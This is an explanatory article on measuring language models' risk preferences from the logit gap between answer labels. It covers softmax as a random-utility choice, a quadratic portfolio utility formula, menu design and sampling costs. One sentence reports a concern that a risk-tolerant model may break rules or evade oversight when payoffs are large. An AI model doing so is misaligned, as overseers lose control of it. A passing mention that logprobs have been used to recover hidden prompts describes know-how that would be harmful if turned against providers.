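# Measuring a language model's risk preferences from its output logits

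## What is being measured, and what a logit is

A language model is a program that continues text. Before each new piece of text, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every piece that could come next. Suppose a researcher asks a model to choose between two gambles, A and B, and to answer with one letter. The difference between the logits for "A" and "B", called the logit gap, may show which gamble the model leans towards and how strongly. Economists have begun to use that gap to estimate a model's risk preference, meaning how much expected reward it gives up to avoid uncertainty.

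In the fullest attempt so far, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), economists Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster gave the same set of investment choices to twelve models from six companies. They read the logits directly where they could and otherwise inferred the gap between them from repeated answers.

"Preference" here means a regularity in a model's answers. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for a disposition to choose one thing over another, whether or not the system is conscious or feels anything. That definition is enough for measuring preferences from logits.

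### Risk, and a choice between two portfolios

A gamble is an option with several possible outcomes, each with its own probability. Its expected value is the average of those outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, offered models a gamble that pays 20 units of a game currency with probability 50% and nothing otherwise. The expected value of this gamble is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10.

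A gamble that pays 12 or 8 with equal probability also has an expected value of 10, but its payoff varies much less. The standard deviation measures this variation. It is the square root of the average squared distance between the outcomes and the expected value, and it is 10 for the first gamble and 2 for the second.

A chooser's attitude to risk shows in its choices between the gamble and a sure payment. Mikaelson and colleagues varied the sure payment from 5 to 15 units to estimate the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that a chooser values exactly as much as the gamble. A risk-neutral chooser considers only expected value, so its certainty equivalent is 10. A risk-averse chooser's is lower, and a risk-seeking chooser's is higher. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had a certainty equivalent of 7.57, so it would give up about a quarter of the gamble's expected value for certainty.

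That figure could reflect a dislike of risk, but someone may also take a small sure sum because she has little use for a larger one. Mikaelson and colleagues note that economic models often combine both causes in a single parameter, and the researchers did not try to separate them.

Buchanan and Foster pose the problem in terms of investments, with an expected return and a standard deviation in place of a list of outcomes. They tell the model that it has two options for its annual financial portfolio and instruct it to "Choose the portfolio you prefer and reply with A or B only." The prompt they use as their illustration then describes these two:

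| Portfolio | Expected return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 10% |
| B | 12% | 20% |

The prompt ends with the words "I choose Option", so the natural continuation is a single letter. A choice problem of this kind is called a menu, and a prompt that leaves room only for the label is called a forced choice.

Portfolio B offers seven more points of expected return than A and twice the spread. If returns follow a bell curve (the prompt leaves the shape open), B is slightly less likely to lose money over the year, at about 27% against 31% for A. But B is more likely to lose a lot. It drops by more than 15% in roughly one year in eleven, compared with about one in forty-four for A. A risk-neutral or risk-seeking chooser takes B, and a mildly risk-averse one may too, because the extra return can outweigh the extra risk. One answer of "B" is therefore compatible with all three attitudes,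 so estimating risk preferences takes many menus with different numbers.

### From the prompt to a letter

A language model works on tokens, which are short units of text: a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, well over a hundred thousand in the case of Meta's Llama 3.1. Given a prompt, the model runs one pass of computation over all its tokens and ends with one logit for every token in the vocabulary. A rule called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. For token $i$ with logit $z_i$,

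$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}},$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting that the user usually controls. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. In a forced choice the process stops after the first draw.

The sum in the denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels when one probability is divided by another:

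$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = e^{(z_A - z_B)/\tau}.$$

At temperature 1, the logit gap $z_A - z_B$ is the logarithm of the odds of answering A rather than B. The odds depend only on this gap, so logits of 18 for A and 17 for B give the same odds as 28 and 27. Tokens other than A and B always receive some probability, so the percentages below are A's share of the combined probability of A and B.

| Logit gap (A minus B) | Odds of A to B | Probability of A |
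|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.37 to 1 | 27% |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |

The same increase in the logit gap changes the probability less when the gap is already large. Moving from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points, while moving from 3 to 5 adds only about four. A model can therefore answer A nearly every time on two menus with very different gaps, which is the main reason to look at the logits as well as the answers.

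Temperature changes how strongly the gap affects the probabilities, without changing the logits. With a gap of 1, the probability of A is 73% at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and 62% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the model gives the higher-scoring label every time, so its answers no longer reveal the size of the gap. Buchanan and Foster keep the temperature at 1 throughout.

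Many interfaces report log probabilities, or logprobs, instead of logits. A logprob is the logarithm of a token's softmax probability at temperature 1. It equals the logit minus a constant shared by all tokens, so the difference between two logprobs equals the logit gap, and either logprobs or logits can be used to compare two labels.

The gap is harder to interpret than to compute. Buchanan and Foster treat it as a scaled difference in utility, the economist's term for how much a chooser values an option, but this interpretation requires its own assumptions.

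### Who can read the logits

Developers of open-weight models publish the models' numerical parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run such a model and record every logit. Seven of the twelve models Buchanan and Foster tested are open-weight models from Google, Meta, Mistral AI and Alibaba. Running one of these models once per menu gives the exact logit gap.

Companies that keep their models' parameters private sell access through an interface that usually returns only text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked the services on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models. Only 23% of the services they could reach returned logprobs, and for only the 5 to 20 most probable tokens. One plausible reason companies withhold logprobs is that researchers have used them to recover hidden prompts and work out parts of a private model's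 internal structure, in earlier work that Chauvin and colleagues cite.

Access to logprobs from the leading commercial models has narrowed. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned logprobs, and that Google's Gemini returned them at version 2.5 Pro but had stopped by 3.1 Pro. Of the three families he compares, only OpenAI's GPT models still returned them, up to GPT-5.4 in his tests. But in a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" for models in the GPT-5 series. Access seems to depend on the particular model and its settings.

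Buchanan and Foster state that OpenAI's interface exposes no logprobs, and they sampled answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini instead. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) uses first-token logprobs from both models, so Buchanan and Foster could probably have read the logprobs directly. The returned list of tokens is truncated, however, and with one version of that paper's prompt, five GPT-4o mini cases dropped out because "yes" or "no" was missing from the list.

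Repeated sampling is the fallback, as *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) notes, but it takes far more queries. Buchanan and Foster gave the closed models each estimation menu 20 times. If the true probability of A is 50%, the share of A answers in 20 draws has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, which is tolerable when hundreds of menus go into one estimate. Menus where the model strongly favors one option are a bigger problem. All 20 answers will usually be A with a gap of 5, and almost certainly with a gap of 10, so it is hard to tell the two gaps apart from the sample.

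Logprobs from a commercial interface also contain noise unrelated to temperature. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" over two weeks, the logprob of each token fluctuated around its average. They attribute such fluctuations to other requests in the same server batch and to differences in hardware and software.

### Why anyone wants the number

People already delegate financial decisions to language models. Buchanan and Foster mention models that negotiate for clients, prepare information for lending decisions and advise households on saving. Someone who asks a model to look after her savings rarely says how much expected return she would give up for a smaller chance of a bad year, and she couldn't specify this for every decision in advance. When she hasn't specified it, the model's choices depend on its default risk preference. The same instruction leads to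 different portfolios if that default differs between companies' models, and one default can affect a whole market if many people delegate to the same few models.

Mikaelson and colleagues add that a risk-tolerant model may be more willing to break rules or evade oversight when the possible payoff is large, and that developers would like to find this out in a harmless test. They also warn that answers to lottery questions may not predict what a model does when it carries out tasks on its own as an agent.

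A stated preference is one that the model reports about itself, for example when asked whether it avoids risk, while a revealed preference is one that a researcher infers from its choices. The distinction comes from economics and related fields, where what people say they want often differs from what they choose. Researchers dispute whether a hypothetical choice counts as revealed. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) and *Mind the Gap* (2026) apply the word to choices in imagined scenarios, while Wang and colleagues reserve it for choices whose consequences the model then faces, such as having to perform the task it picked. Buchanan and Foster use "revealed preference" in the hypothetical sense, since no one pays out on their portfolios.

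Whether the logit gap can be called a risk preference depends on three questions about how it behaves. One is whether it changes with the gambles. In the example menu, raising portfolio B's expected return from 12% to 14% should shift the gap towards B, and raising B's standard deviation should shift it away from B if the model is risk-averse.

The gap also has to favour the same portfolio after relabelling and reordering. If it is 1 in favour of the first option, swapping the two portfolios should change it to −1. If it stays at 1, it comes from the letter or the position, not the portfolios.

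The last question is whether the gap predicts what the model otherwise says and does. Buchanan and Foster compare a one-token answer to the fast, associative judgement that psychologists distinguish from deliberate reasoning, and they limit their claim to a model's default before it reasons. Many current models reason at length before they answer, so a gap measured in a single pass is of practical use only if it is related to the choices those models make after reasoning, the prices they put on gambles, the actions they take and how they describe themselves.

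## When a difference in logits can be read as a difference in utility

Softmax by definition converts logits into the probabilities of a random choice, but reading the logit gap as a difference in utility also requires an assumption about the particular model, which can be false.

### Softmax as a noisy choice

People who face the same options twice do not always choose the same one. Economists often describe this with a random utility model, in which each option has a fixed utility plus a random shock and the person chooses the option with the highest total. In the standard version, Daniel McFadden's conditional logit model of 1972, the shocks are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The probability that a shock falls below $\epsilon$ is $\exp(-\exp(-\epsilon))$.

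Buchanan and Foster prove that softmax sampling gives the same choice probabilities, with logits in place of the fixed utilities. Add a shock to every logit, scaled by the temperature,

$$U_i = z_i + \tau\epsilon_i,$$

and take the token with the largest total. To find the probability that token $i$ wins, hold its shock fixed. Every other token must then fall below a known level, and because the shocks are independent, the probability that they all do is the product of the separate probabilities. Averaging that product over all values of $\epsilon_i$, with $t = e^{-\epsilon_i}$, leaves

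$$P(i) = \int_0^\infty e^{-Kt}\,dt = \frac{1}{K}, \qquad K = \sum_j e^{(z_j - z_i)/\tau}.$$

Multiplying the top and bottom of $1/K$ by $e^{z_i/\tau}$ gives the softmax formula. For example, with logits of 18 for A and 17 for B at temperature 1, the model chooses B when B's shock exceeds A's by more than 1. This happens 27% of the time, which matches the softmax probability of B.

An economist who studies people sees only their choices, so she has to infer the fixed utilities and assume a distribution for the shocks. With an open-weight model, she can record the logits, and she knows the exact distribution of the shocks because the sampling rule creates them.

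But the theorem applies to every token a model samples, including the next word of a poem. If "sea" has a higher logit than "hills" after "The moon hung over the", nobody would conclude that the model prefers seas to hills. Any list of positive probabilities fits the conditional logit model, since the logarithm of each probability can be used as a utility. The equivalence therefore holds however the model behaves on a single menu, so it is not evidence of a preference.

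A large logit gap can also occur between options of almost equal value. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) examined the first word of models' answers to mathematics problems, usually something like "First" or "Let". In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the most likely first word had an average probability of 0.653 and the twentieth most likely had 0.000013, a ratio that corresponds to nearly 11 logits. The model solved 87.7% of the problems when it started with the most likely word and 85.4% when it was forced to start with the twentieth.

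### A utility formula for portfolios

To connect logits to utility, Buchanan and Foster assume that the logit of each option's label has the form

$$z_i = \kappa V_i + \zeta$$

(they write $u$ for the logit). $V_i$ is the utility of the option. The scale κ is a positive number that converts utility into logits. The term ζ stands for anything in the prompt that raises or lowers all the logits together, so it cancels when one label's logit is subtracted from the other's:

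$$z_A - z_B = \kappa\,(V_A - V_B).$$

They then choose a formula for the utility of a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ:

$$V = \mu - \beta R, \qquad R = \mu^2 + \sigma^2.$$

The formula describes a chooser who values a return of $x$ percent at $x - \beta x^2$. The average of $x$ is μ and the average of $x^2$ is $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$, which gives the expression for $V$. Greater spread lowers $V$ when β is positive and raises it when β is negative.

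In the example menu, $R_A = 5^2 + 10^2 = 125$ and $R_B = 12^2 + 20^2 = 544$. Therefore

$$V_A - V_B = (5 - 125\beta) - (12 - 544\beta) = -7 + 419\beta.$$

The difference is zero at β = 7/419, or about 0.0167. A chooser with a smaller β leans towards B, and one with a larger β leans towards A. With an illustrative κ of 0.5, the formula gives these probabilities at temperature 1:

| β | V(A) − V(B) | Logit gap | Probability of A |
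|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7 | −3.5 | 3% |
| 0.01 | −2.81 | −1.41 | 20% |
| 0.0167 | about 0 | about 0 | 50% |
| 0.03 | 5.57 | 2.79 | 94% |

The highest β that Buchanan and Foster estimated was about 0.011, so the formula puts all twelve of their models on B's side here.

Because the coefficient on μ is fixed at 1, κ is the number of logits that one extra percentage point of expected return adds when R stays the same. Both parameters depend on the units. If the researcher wrote returns as fractions (0.05 instead of 5), the indifference point would be 1.67 instead of 0.0167.

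The quadratic value $x - \beta x^2$ peaks at $x = 1/(2\beta)$, so a chooser with β = 0.0167 would rather earn 30% than 40%. Buchanan and Foster use the formula as an approximation. Expected returns in their menus go no higher than 18%, so a higher expected return always raises $V$ as long as β is below about 0.028.

### Why the formula is linear in β

Apesteguia and Ballester (2018), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, showed that in a random utility model with the usual utility formulas, a more risk-averse chooser can be more likely to take the riskier gamble. Their working-paper version, Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), starts with a choice between a sure \$5 and a gamble that pays \$1 with probability 90% and \$60 with probability 10%. The utility of an amount $m$ is $m^{1-\omega}/(1-\omega)$, where ω measures risk aversion. A chooser with ω below 0.19 prefers the gamble.

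Putting these utilities into the logit model gives the following:

| Risk aversion (ω) | Probability of choosing the gamble |
|---|---|
| 0 | 87% |
| 0.32 | 33% |
| 0.75 | 22% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 44% |

The probability of choosing the gamble falls until ω reaches about 0.75 and then rises again. As ω grows, the utility of every amount of \$1 or more approaches zero, so the difference in utility between the two options shrinks and noise increasingly determines the choice. A researcher who sees someone choose this gamble a third of the time can't tell whether ω is 0.32 or 2. There is also a limit to the risk aversion she can estimate, however cautious the person is.

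The problem affects real estimates. When Apesteguia and Ballester reanalysed the choices of 253 Danish adults, the logit model gave an estimate of about 1.5 for ω among the most risk-averse fifth. A model that avoids the problem by adding the noise to ω itself gave about 1.9.

They also proved that for a random utility model to be safe, the utility of the riskier option minus that of the safer one must keep falling as risk aversion rises. The portfolio formula meets this condition. In the example menu, $V_B - V_A = 7 - 419\beta$, which drops by 0.419 whenever β rises by 0.001. Buchanan and Foster cite this result as their reason for making $V$ linear in β. Linearity ensures that different values of β imply different probabilities, but it is not evidence that a language model values portfolios this way.

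In *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, Keffert and Schweizer (2024) accept the criticism but think it goes too far. Suppose one gamble pays 10 or 100, and another replaces the 100 with an equal chance of 90 or 110. A moderately risk-averse chooser clearly prefers the first. Someone who cares almost entirely about the worst outcome is nearly indifferent, because both gambles can pay as little as 10. Her weaker preference is sensible, so the problem in such cases is the pair of gambles, not the model of choice.

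They also point out that differences in expected utility are identified only up to a scaling factor, so the estimates depend on how the researcher treats the noise. When they imposed one noise level on everyone in the Danish data, the estimates of risk aversion fell in a narrow range. When they estimated a noise level for each person, the results mostly agreed with those of other methods. Buchanan and Foster similarly estimate a separate κ for each language model, but they still need that κ to hold for all the menus the model sees.

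### One scale for every menu

If κ could differ from menu to menu, a researcher could fit any logit gap of the right sign by choosing κ for that menu, so the size of the gap would carry no information about utility.

Variation in κ can also distort the estimate of β. Suppose that a model's true β is 0.01 and that κ is 0.5 on the example menu, which gives a gap of −1.41. In another menu, A offers 4% with a standard deviation of 10%, and B offers 6% with 30%. Here $V_A - V_B = -2 + 820 \times 0.01 = 6.2$, so the gap should be 3.1. If κ drops to 0.25 on this menu, the gap is only 1.55. A researcher who assumes that κ is the same on both menus would solve the two equations for κ and β and get β = 0.0076, about a quarter too low. She could not detect the error from two menus alone, but with hundreds she would see that the formula fits some gaps poorly.

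Buchanan and Foster chose their main menus to have large differences in return and risk. As a check, they repeated the estimate with menus drawn at random from the same grid. κ rose for all seven open-weight models, by between 7% and 47%. For Alibaba's Qwen 3 14B, it rose from 0.63 to 0.87, and the formula explained 63% of the variation in the model's gaps, down from 94%. Some of that drop is expected, since menus with smaller differences leave less variation to explain. β changed by at most 12% in any model.

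The most likely explanation is that the logit gap grows quickly when two portfolios are close and then flattens as they move apart. If so, κ is not constant, and a gap of 4 does not mean twice the utility difference of a gap of 2. This seems to affect the estimated trade-off between risk and return much less than it affects the scale, at least when the menu sample changes. But a shorter prompt with the same numbers cut the estimated β of Mistral AI's Ministral 3 8B by more than half, although $V$ is supposed to depend only on the portfolios.

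Softmax alone converts logits to choice probabilities. Getting from those probabilities to utility requires a constant κ, which Buchanan and Foster introduce as an assumption. In their conclusion, however, they claim that softmax leads from logits to utility with no further assumption.

Work on probabilities in other settings gives further reason to doubt that the size of a logit gap tracks a quantity in the prompt. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) told models that someone had drawn a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red ones. The correct probability for "red" is 50.2%, but GPT-4o gave 99.7%. The logit gap between "red" and "blue" was therefore about 5.8, when it should have been 0.01. GPT-4o's answer reflected which number was larger, but almost nothing about how much larger it was. The models tested are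 older, but four of them, including GPT-4o, are also in the portfolio study.

Newer models have a related weakness. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026), who also co-wrote the portfolio study, told six models to choose one letter with a stated probability, ranging from 1% to 99%, and another letter otherwise. Without a random-number tool, none of the models reliably matched the stated probabilities, and showing them their earlier choices did not solve the problem. Foster notes that his results agree with other studies in which models asked to sample from a distribution return its most likely value.

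Neither experiment measures preferences, and a chooser can have a steady strength of preference but still be bad at randomising on request, so these failures do not refute the utility formula. They do mean that a 75% probability of answering A cannot be read as a judgement that A is three-quarters favoured without separate evidence.

Training may partly explain such extreme probabilities. Developers usually take a base model, trained only to predict text, and train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. When Kim and No trained models with rewards for correct solutions, the probability of the most likely first word rose steadily. This method gives every word in a successful answer the same credit, so a common opening word gains probability each time the answer is right, even if the word contributed nothing. They also found that the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma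 4 31B put nearly all its probability on one opening word, while the base version spread it more widely. The comparison does not show which part of the later training was responsible, and findings about opening words may not apply to answer labels.

If training stretched every gap between A and B by the same factor, the measurement of risk aversion would survive. The gap is

$$z_A - z_B = \kappa\,(\mu_A - \mu_B) - \kappa\beta\,(R_A - R_B),$$

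and β is the ratio of the two coefficients with the sign reversed. Doubling every gap doubles both coefficients, so κ doubles and β stays the same. Uneven stretching is more harmful. If training pushed moderate gaps to extremes and left small ones alone, κ would vary from menu to menu, with the consequences described above.

### Preference or confidence

The gap between two labels' logits might not measure a preference, even if it changes smoothly with return and risk and the quadratic formula fits it well. When a model answers a factual multiple-choice question, the gap usually reflects how strongly it favours one answer as correct. A portfolio menu looks a lot like an exam question, so a model might treat it as one and pick the portfolio that a finance textbook would recommend, such as the one with more return per unit of risk (0.6 for B and 0.5 for A in the example). The gap would then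 reflect the model's confidence about the expected answer.

Economists face a version of this ambiguity with people. In the logit model that Apesteguia and Ballester describe, utility is multiplied by a precision parameter, which has the same role as κ. They note that economists typically interpret this parameter as a measure of rationality, because a person with a high value picks her better option more consistently. Only the product of κ and the difference in utility is observable, so a logit gap of 2 could come from a big difference in utility and a low κ, or from a small difference and a high κ. Gemma 4 31B's estimated κ is about forty times that of Llama 3.1 8B, but this doesn't imply that Gemma's utility function gives returns forty times as much weight.

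The distinction matters less to someone who hands a portfolio decision to a model with the same prompt, because β describes the trade-off she will get whether the model has a stable preference or is guessing the expected answer. It matters much more to a researcher who wants to know how the model will behave elsewhere. If the model is guessing, its choices should change when the prompt suggests a different expectation, for instance by saying that the question comes from a class on aggressive investing, and they should change less if it has a stable preference for safety. This test is also imperfect, since a model might treat such a remark as an instruction.

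### Which assumptions can be tested

Buchanan and Foster have a reasonable reply to many of these doubts. They say that the architecture does not guarantee consistent preferences, and they treat consistency as a restriction to check. For each open-weight model, the main estimate fits two parameters, κ and β, to up to 680 menus with their mirrors. Softmax does not force hundreds of logit gaps to fit a two-parameter formula, so a good fit is a finding about the model. They also test whether the gaps stay the same when irrelevant features of the menu change, such as the order of the options or the presence of a clearly worse third portfolio.

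A sharper check on κ needs no utility formula at all. If κ is constant and each portfolio has one utility, gaps must add up, because

$$\kappa(V_A - V_B) + \kappa(V_B - V_C) = \kappa(V_A - V_C).$$

If differences in logits are differences in utility, a gap of 2 between A and B and a gap of 1 between B and C imply a gap of 3 between A and C. If the logit gap flattens for large differences, the measured gap between A and C will be less than 3. Buchanan and Foster use this sum as a target when they retrain a model to have a chosen risk preference. When they test the original models for consistency, they check only whether the signs agree, which is a weaker requirement.

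They report that a model ranks portfolios fairly consistently, but the strength of its preferences shifts with how the menu is presented. The direction of the logit gap therefore has better support than its size. This is a bigger problem for estimating κ than β, because β can also be estimated from which option the model prefers. A researcher can raise B's expected return step by step until the model switches from A to B. At that point the two utilities are equal, and the formula gives β without any assumption about how many logits correspond to a unit of utility.

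## Writing the choices and reading the answer tokens

### Choosing the menus

To find the point where a model switches from one portfolio to the other, a researcher needs menus on both sides of it. Under the portfolio formula, a chooser is indifferent when β equals the riskier portfolio's extra return divided by its extra R. Each menu therefore has its own switching point:

| Safer portfolio (return, standard deviation) | Riskier portfolio | Extra return | Extra R | β at indifference |
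|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4%, 10% | 6%, 30% | 2 | 820 | 0.0024 |
| 4%, 10% | 10%, 30% | 6 | 884 | 0.0068 |
| 5%, 10% | 12%, 20% | 7 | 419 | 0.0167 |

Buchanan and Foster estimate β between 0.003 and 0.011 for their twelve models. For β in this range, the formula predicts that every model takes the safer portfolio in the top row and the riskier one in the bottom row, so their choices would differ only on the middle menu.

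They draw their menus from a grid of 170 portfolios, with expected returns at every whole percentage from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55% in steps of five points. Of the 14,365 possible pairs, they discard 769 because one of the differences the estimate relies on is zero. The count matches the 765 pairs with equal expected returns plus the four with equal R, such as a 10% return with a standard deviation of 15% and a 15% return with a standard deviation of 10%.

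Buchanan and Foster also leave out of the estimate any pair in which one portfolio has both the higher return and the lower risk. Half of the 12,240 pairs that differ in both return and standard deviation are of this kind. The formula picks the better portfolio whether β is 0.003 or 0.011, so the choice doesn't help distinguish the two values. The size of the logit gap could in principle help, but return and risk both favor the same portfolio in these pairs, so the gap is large, and κ seems least constant for large gaps. They use these pairs to test the models' consistency instead.

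An algorithm then picks 680 menus from what remains. It adds one menu at a time, always the one that most increases

$$\overline{\Delta\mu^2}\;\overline{\Delta R^2} - \left(\overline{\Delta\mu\,\Delta R}\right)^2,$$

where Δμ and ΔR are the differences in return and in R between the two portfolios, and the bars denote averages over menus. If the extra R were always 60 times the extra return, this quantity would be zero, and nobody could tell whether a model was reacting to return or to risk. The criterion rewards large differences that do not move in step. A good set might include a menu with 2% and 10% against 18% and 15%, which adds a lot of return for little risk, and another with 2% and 10% against 3% and 55%, which does the reverse.

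The two differences can't vary completely independently, though, because Buchanan and Foster excluded menus where the higher return comes with the lower risk, which their ideal design would include. In every remaining menu, return and R rise together.

### Why indifference matters when only answers are visible

Extreme menus are useful if the researcher can read logits, since a logit gap of 7 is as easy to record as a gap of 0.7. They are a poor choice when the model returns only a letter, because the information in one sampled answer is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of answering A. This product falls from 0.25 at indifference to 0.045 at a gap of 3 and 0.007 at a gap of 5.

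GPT-4o's estimated parameters (κ of 0.38 and β of 0.007) imply a logit gap of about 4.9 for the menu that adds 16 points of return, so one answer provides about 1/34 as much information as an answer at indifference. For the menu that adds one point of return and 45 points of standard deviation, the gap is about 7.4 and the fraction is about 1/400.

Buchanan and Foster recommend starting with a broad set of menus and then using most of the queries near the estimated switching point. They instead gave every closed model the same 400 menus to keep the results comparable, and they acknowledge that menus tailored to each model would be more efficient.

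### Reading one position in the reply

Using letters as labels keeps the answer to one token, so a choice between A and B takes a single pass. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) estimates that reading a model's probabilities for 300 three-letter airport codes takes 300 to 900 passes, because a code can span several tokens.

The researcher also has to make sure that the letter comes next, because a chat model might begin its reply with "Sure", "I" or "Based on". For the open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster therefore begin the model's turn with "I choose Option", a technique called prefilling. The model continues the sentence as if it had written those words itself. For the closed models, they put the same words at the end of the user's message, so the model still begins its own reply. The two groups of models answer slightly different prompts.

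Spacing can also affect a model's answers. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how researchers misread probabilities at a single answer position. One Mistral model's chat format left out a space before the reply, and on the paper's test prompt the model began with an answer letter instead of the number the researchers wanted in 47% of cases. Adding the space cut this to under 2%. The paper also cites work by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues in which spacing differences changed accuracy on multiple-choice tests by up to 11%.

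### Adding up the spellings of a label

A model's vocabulary usually contains several versions of each letter, such as "A" with and without a leading space. Buchanan and Foster add up the probabilities of all the versions. In logits, the score for label A becomes

$$\ell_A = \log \sum_{v \in T_A} e^{z_v},$$

where $T_A$ is the set of tokens that count as A, and the logit gap is $\ell_A - \ell_B$. Their rule strips the spaces from every token in the vocabulary and ignores case. For Llama 3.1 this gives seven tokens for A and eight for B.

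Ignoring case creates a possible problem, since "a" is also an English word and "b" is not. *Survey Response Generation* (2025), a comparison of ways to get survey answers from language models, also sums the tokens that stand for one option, but only where each token identifies a single option, which "a" does not. The article "a" is unlikely to follow "I choose Option", so the effect on the open-weight models is probably small, but Buchanan and Foster do not report its size.

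If this error occurred, swapping the portfolios would not cancel it completely. Suppose "A" has a probability of 80%, "B" has 10% and the article has 5%. Counting the article as A raises the gap from 2.08 to 2.14. If the portfolios are swapped, so that "A" has 10% and "B" has 80%, the article moves the gap from −2.08 to −1.67. This change is much bigger because the 5% is added to 10% instead of 80%. Buchanan and Foster take half the difference between the two gaps, which would remove a constant advantage for A. Here it gives 1.91 instead of 2.08, about 8% too small.

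With an open-weight model, a researcher can check this easily by storing the logit of each version separately and estimating β again with only the capital letters. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi et al., 2025) uses a similar rule, accepting only the exact label with at most two spaces or line breaks before it. If the two estimates differ, the researcher can let the model generate a few more words after "a" to see whether it was the option label or the start of a phrase.

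A capital letter can also mislead. Cappelletti and colleagues give the example "A possible answer could be C", where the first token looks like a choice of A. This risk is greater for the closed models in the portfolio study, because their answers don't begin with prefilled words.

### How much probability the labels hold

The logit gap compares only A and B, so it can be computed even when the model is almost certain to write something else. A researcher should therefore also check the total probability of the two labels. Buchanan and Foster call this total probability "completeness" and average it over 7,786 prompts for each open-weight model. The average is at least 0.996 for five of the seven models, 0.902 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.758 for Llama 3.1 70B. The 70B model thus puts about a quarter of its probability on other tokens, and its completeness falls to 0.670 with a reworded prompt.

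Guo and colleagues show that a reading can fail badly when the permitted answers receive a tiny share of the probability. Their prompt quoted a reading-comprehension question that ended with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D. It then asked how many of 100 readers would get the question right, and allowed only the answers 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In one case, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B gave "A" a probability of almost 1 and the five numbers a combined 0.000000000005, because it was answering the quoted question first.

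Rescaling the probabilities of the five permitted answers to add up to 100% produces a forecast even when their original total is small. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, forecasts made this way scored 0.49 at separating correct from incorrect answers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Prefilling "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the score to 0.62. In all nine models tested, it also raised the median total probability on the permitted answers from below one half to above it.

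The comparison can still be informative when the share is low. In another test, Guo and colleagues compared the scores for "True" and "False" as a measure of whether the model's own answer was right. The two words together had a median probability below one in ten million, yet the comparison scored 0.66 on one set of questions and 0.86 on another. A low share indicates that the model was about to write something else, but only a separate check against the target can show whether the comparison is informative.

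Guo and colleagues treat a median share below one half as a collapse, and Llama 3.1 70B is above that line on average. But the missing quarter of the probability could still change its gap. Suppose A has 50% and B has 25.8%, a gap of 0.66, and the remaining 24.2% goes to tokens that come before a choice, such as an asterisk that opens bold text. Buchanan and Foster mention this kind of formatting as a possible cause of stray first tokens. If all those replies went on to choose B, the odds would be even and the gap would be 0. If they all went on to choose A, it would be 1.06. At the model's estimated κ of 0.16, a shift of 0.66 corresponds to about four percentage points of expected return. A researcher can narrow this range by listing the most likely other tokens, letting the model continue from each one and recording which portfolio it picks.

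The share also affects which menus enter the estimate. Buchanan and Foster keep only the menus that pass filters for readable answers and completeness. Their main estimate for Llama 3.1 8B uses 200 of the 680 menus. They keep all 680 for the 70B model, even though its average share is lower, so something other than the average share must explain the difference.

Some researchers avoid missing labels by blocking all other tokens, and *Survey Response Generation* includes a method like this. The model then has to give a valid answer, but the labels' share of the probability is always 1, so it can't be used to detect a problem.

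Prefilling does not guarantee a high share either. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models pick numbers, calculated the probability that the reply is a valid number. For a Mistral 7B model with a prefilled reply, this probability was below 0.0001 for every number range tested.

### Repeated sampling and its cost

Buchanan and Foster collect 20 answers from a closed model for each estimation menu. With 400 menus and their swapped versions, the estimate alone takes 16,000 queries per model, and most of the menus that test consistency need another 20 to 50 queries each. An open-weight model needs only 1,360 passes for the full set of 680 estimation menus.

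The precision of a sampled share improves slowly. Near indifference, a standard error of one percentage point takes 2,500 answers to one menu. Lopsided choices are hard to measure by sampling even when the logit gap is well below 5. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, a model asked 300 times at temperature 1 to name a destination chose Chicago's O'Hare airport 97% of the time and Midway, also in Chicago, the other 3%. A menu with that split has a true gap of about 3.5, but 20 sampled answers would be unanimous more than half the time.

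Some studies sample even fewer answers. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) reads log probabilities where the interface returns them and otherwise samples ten answers at temperature 1, so the shares estimated from those samples can only be multiples of 10%.

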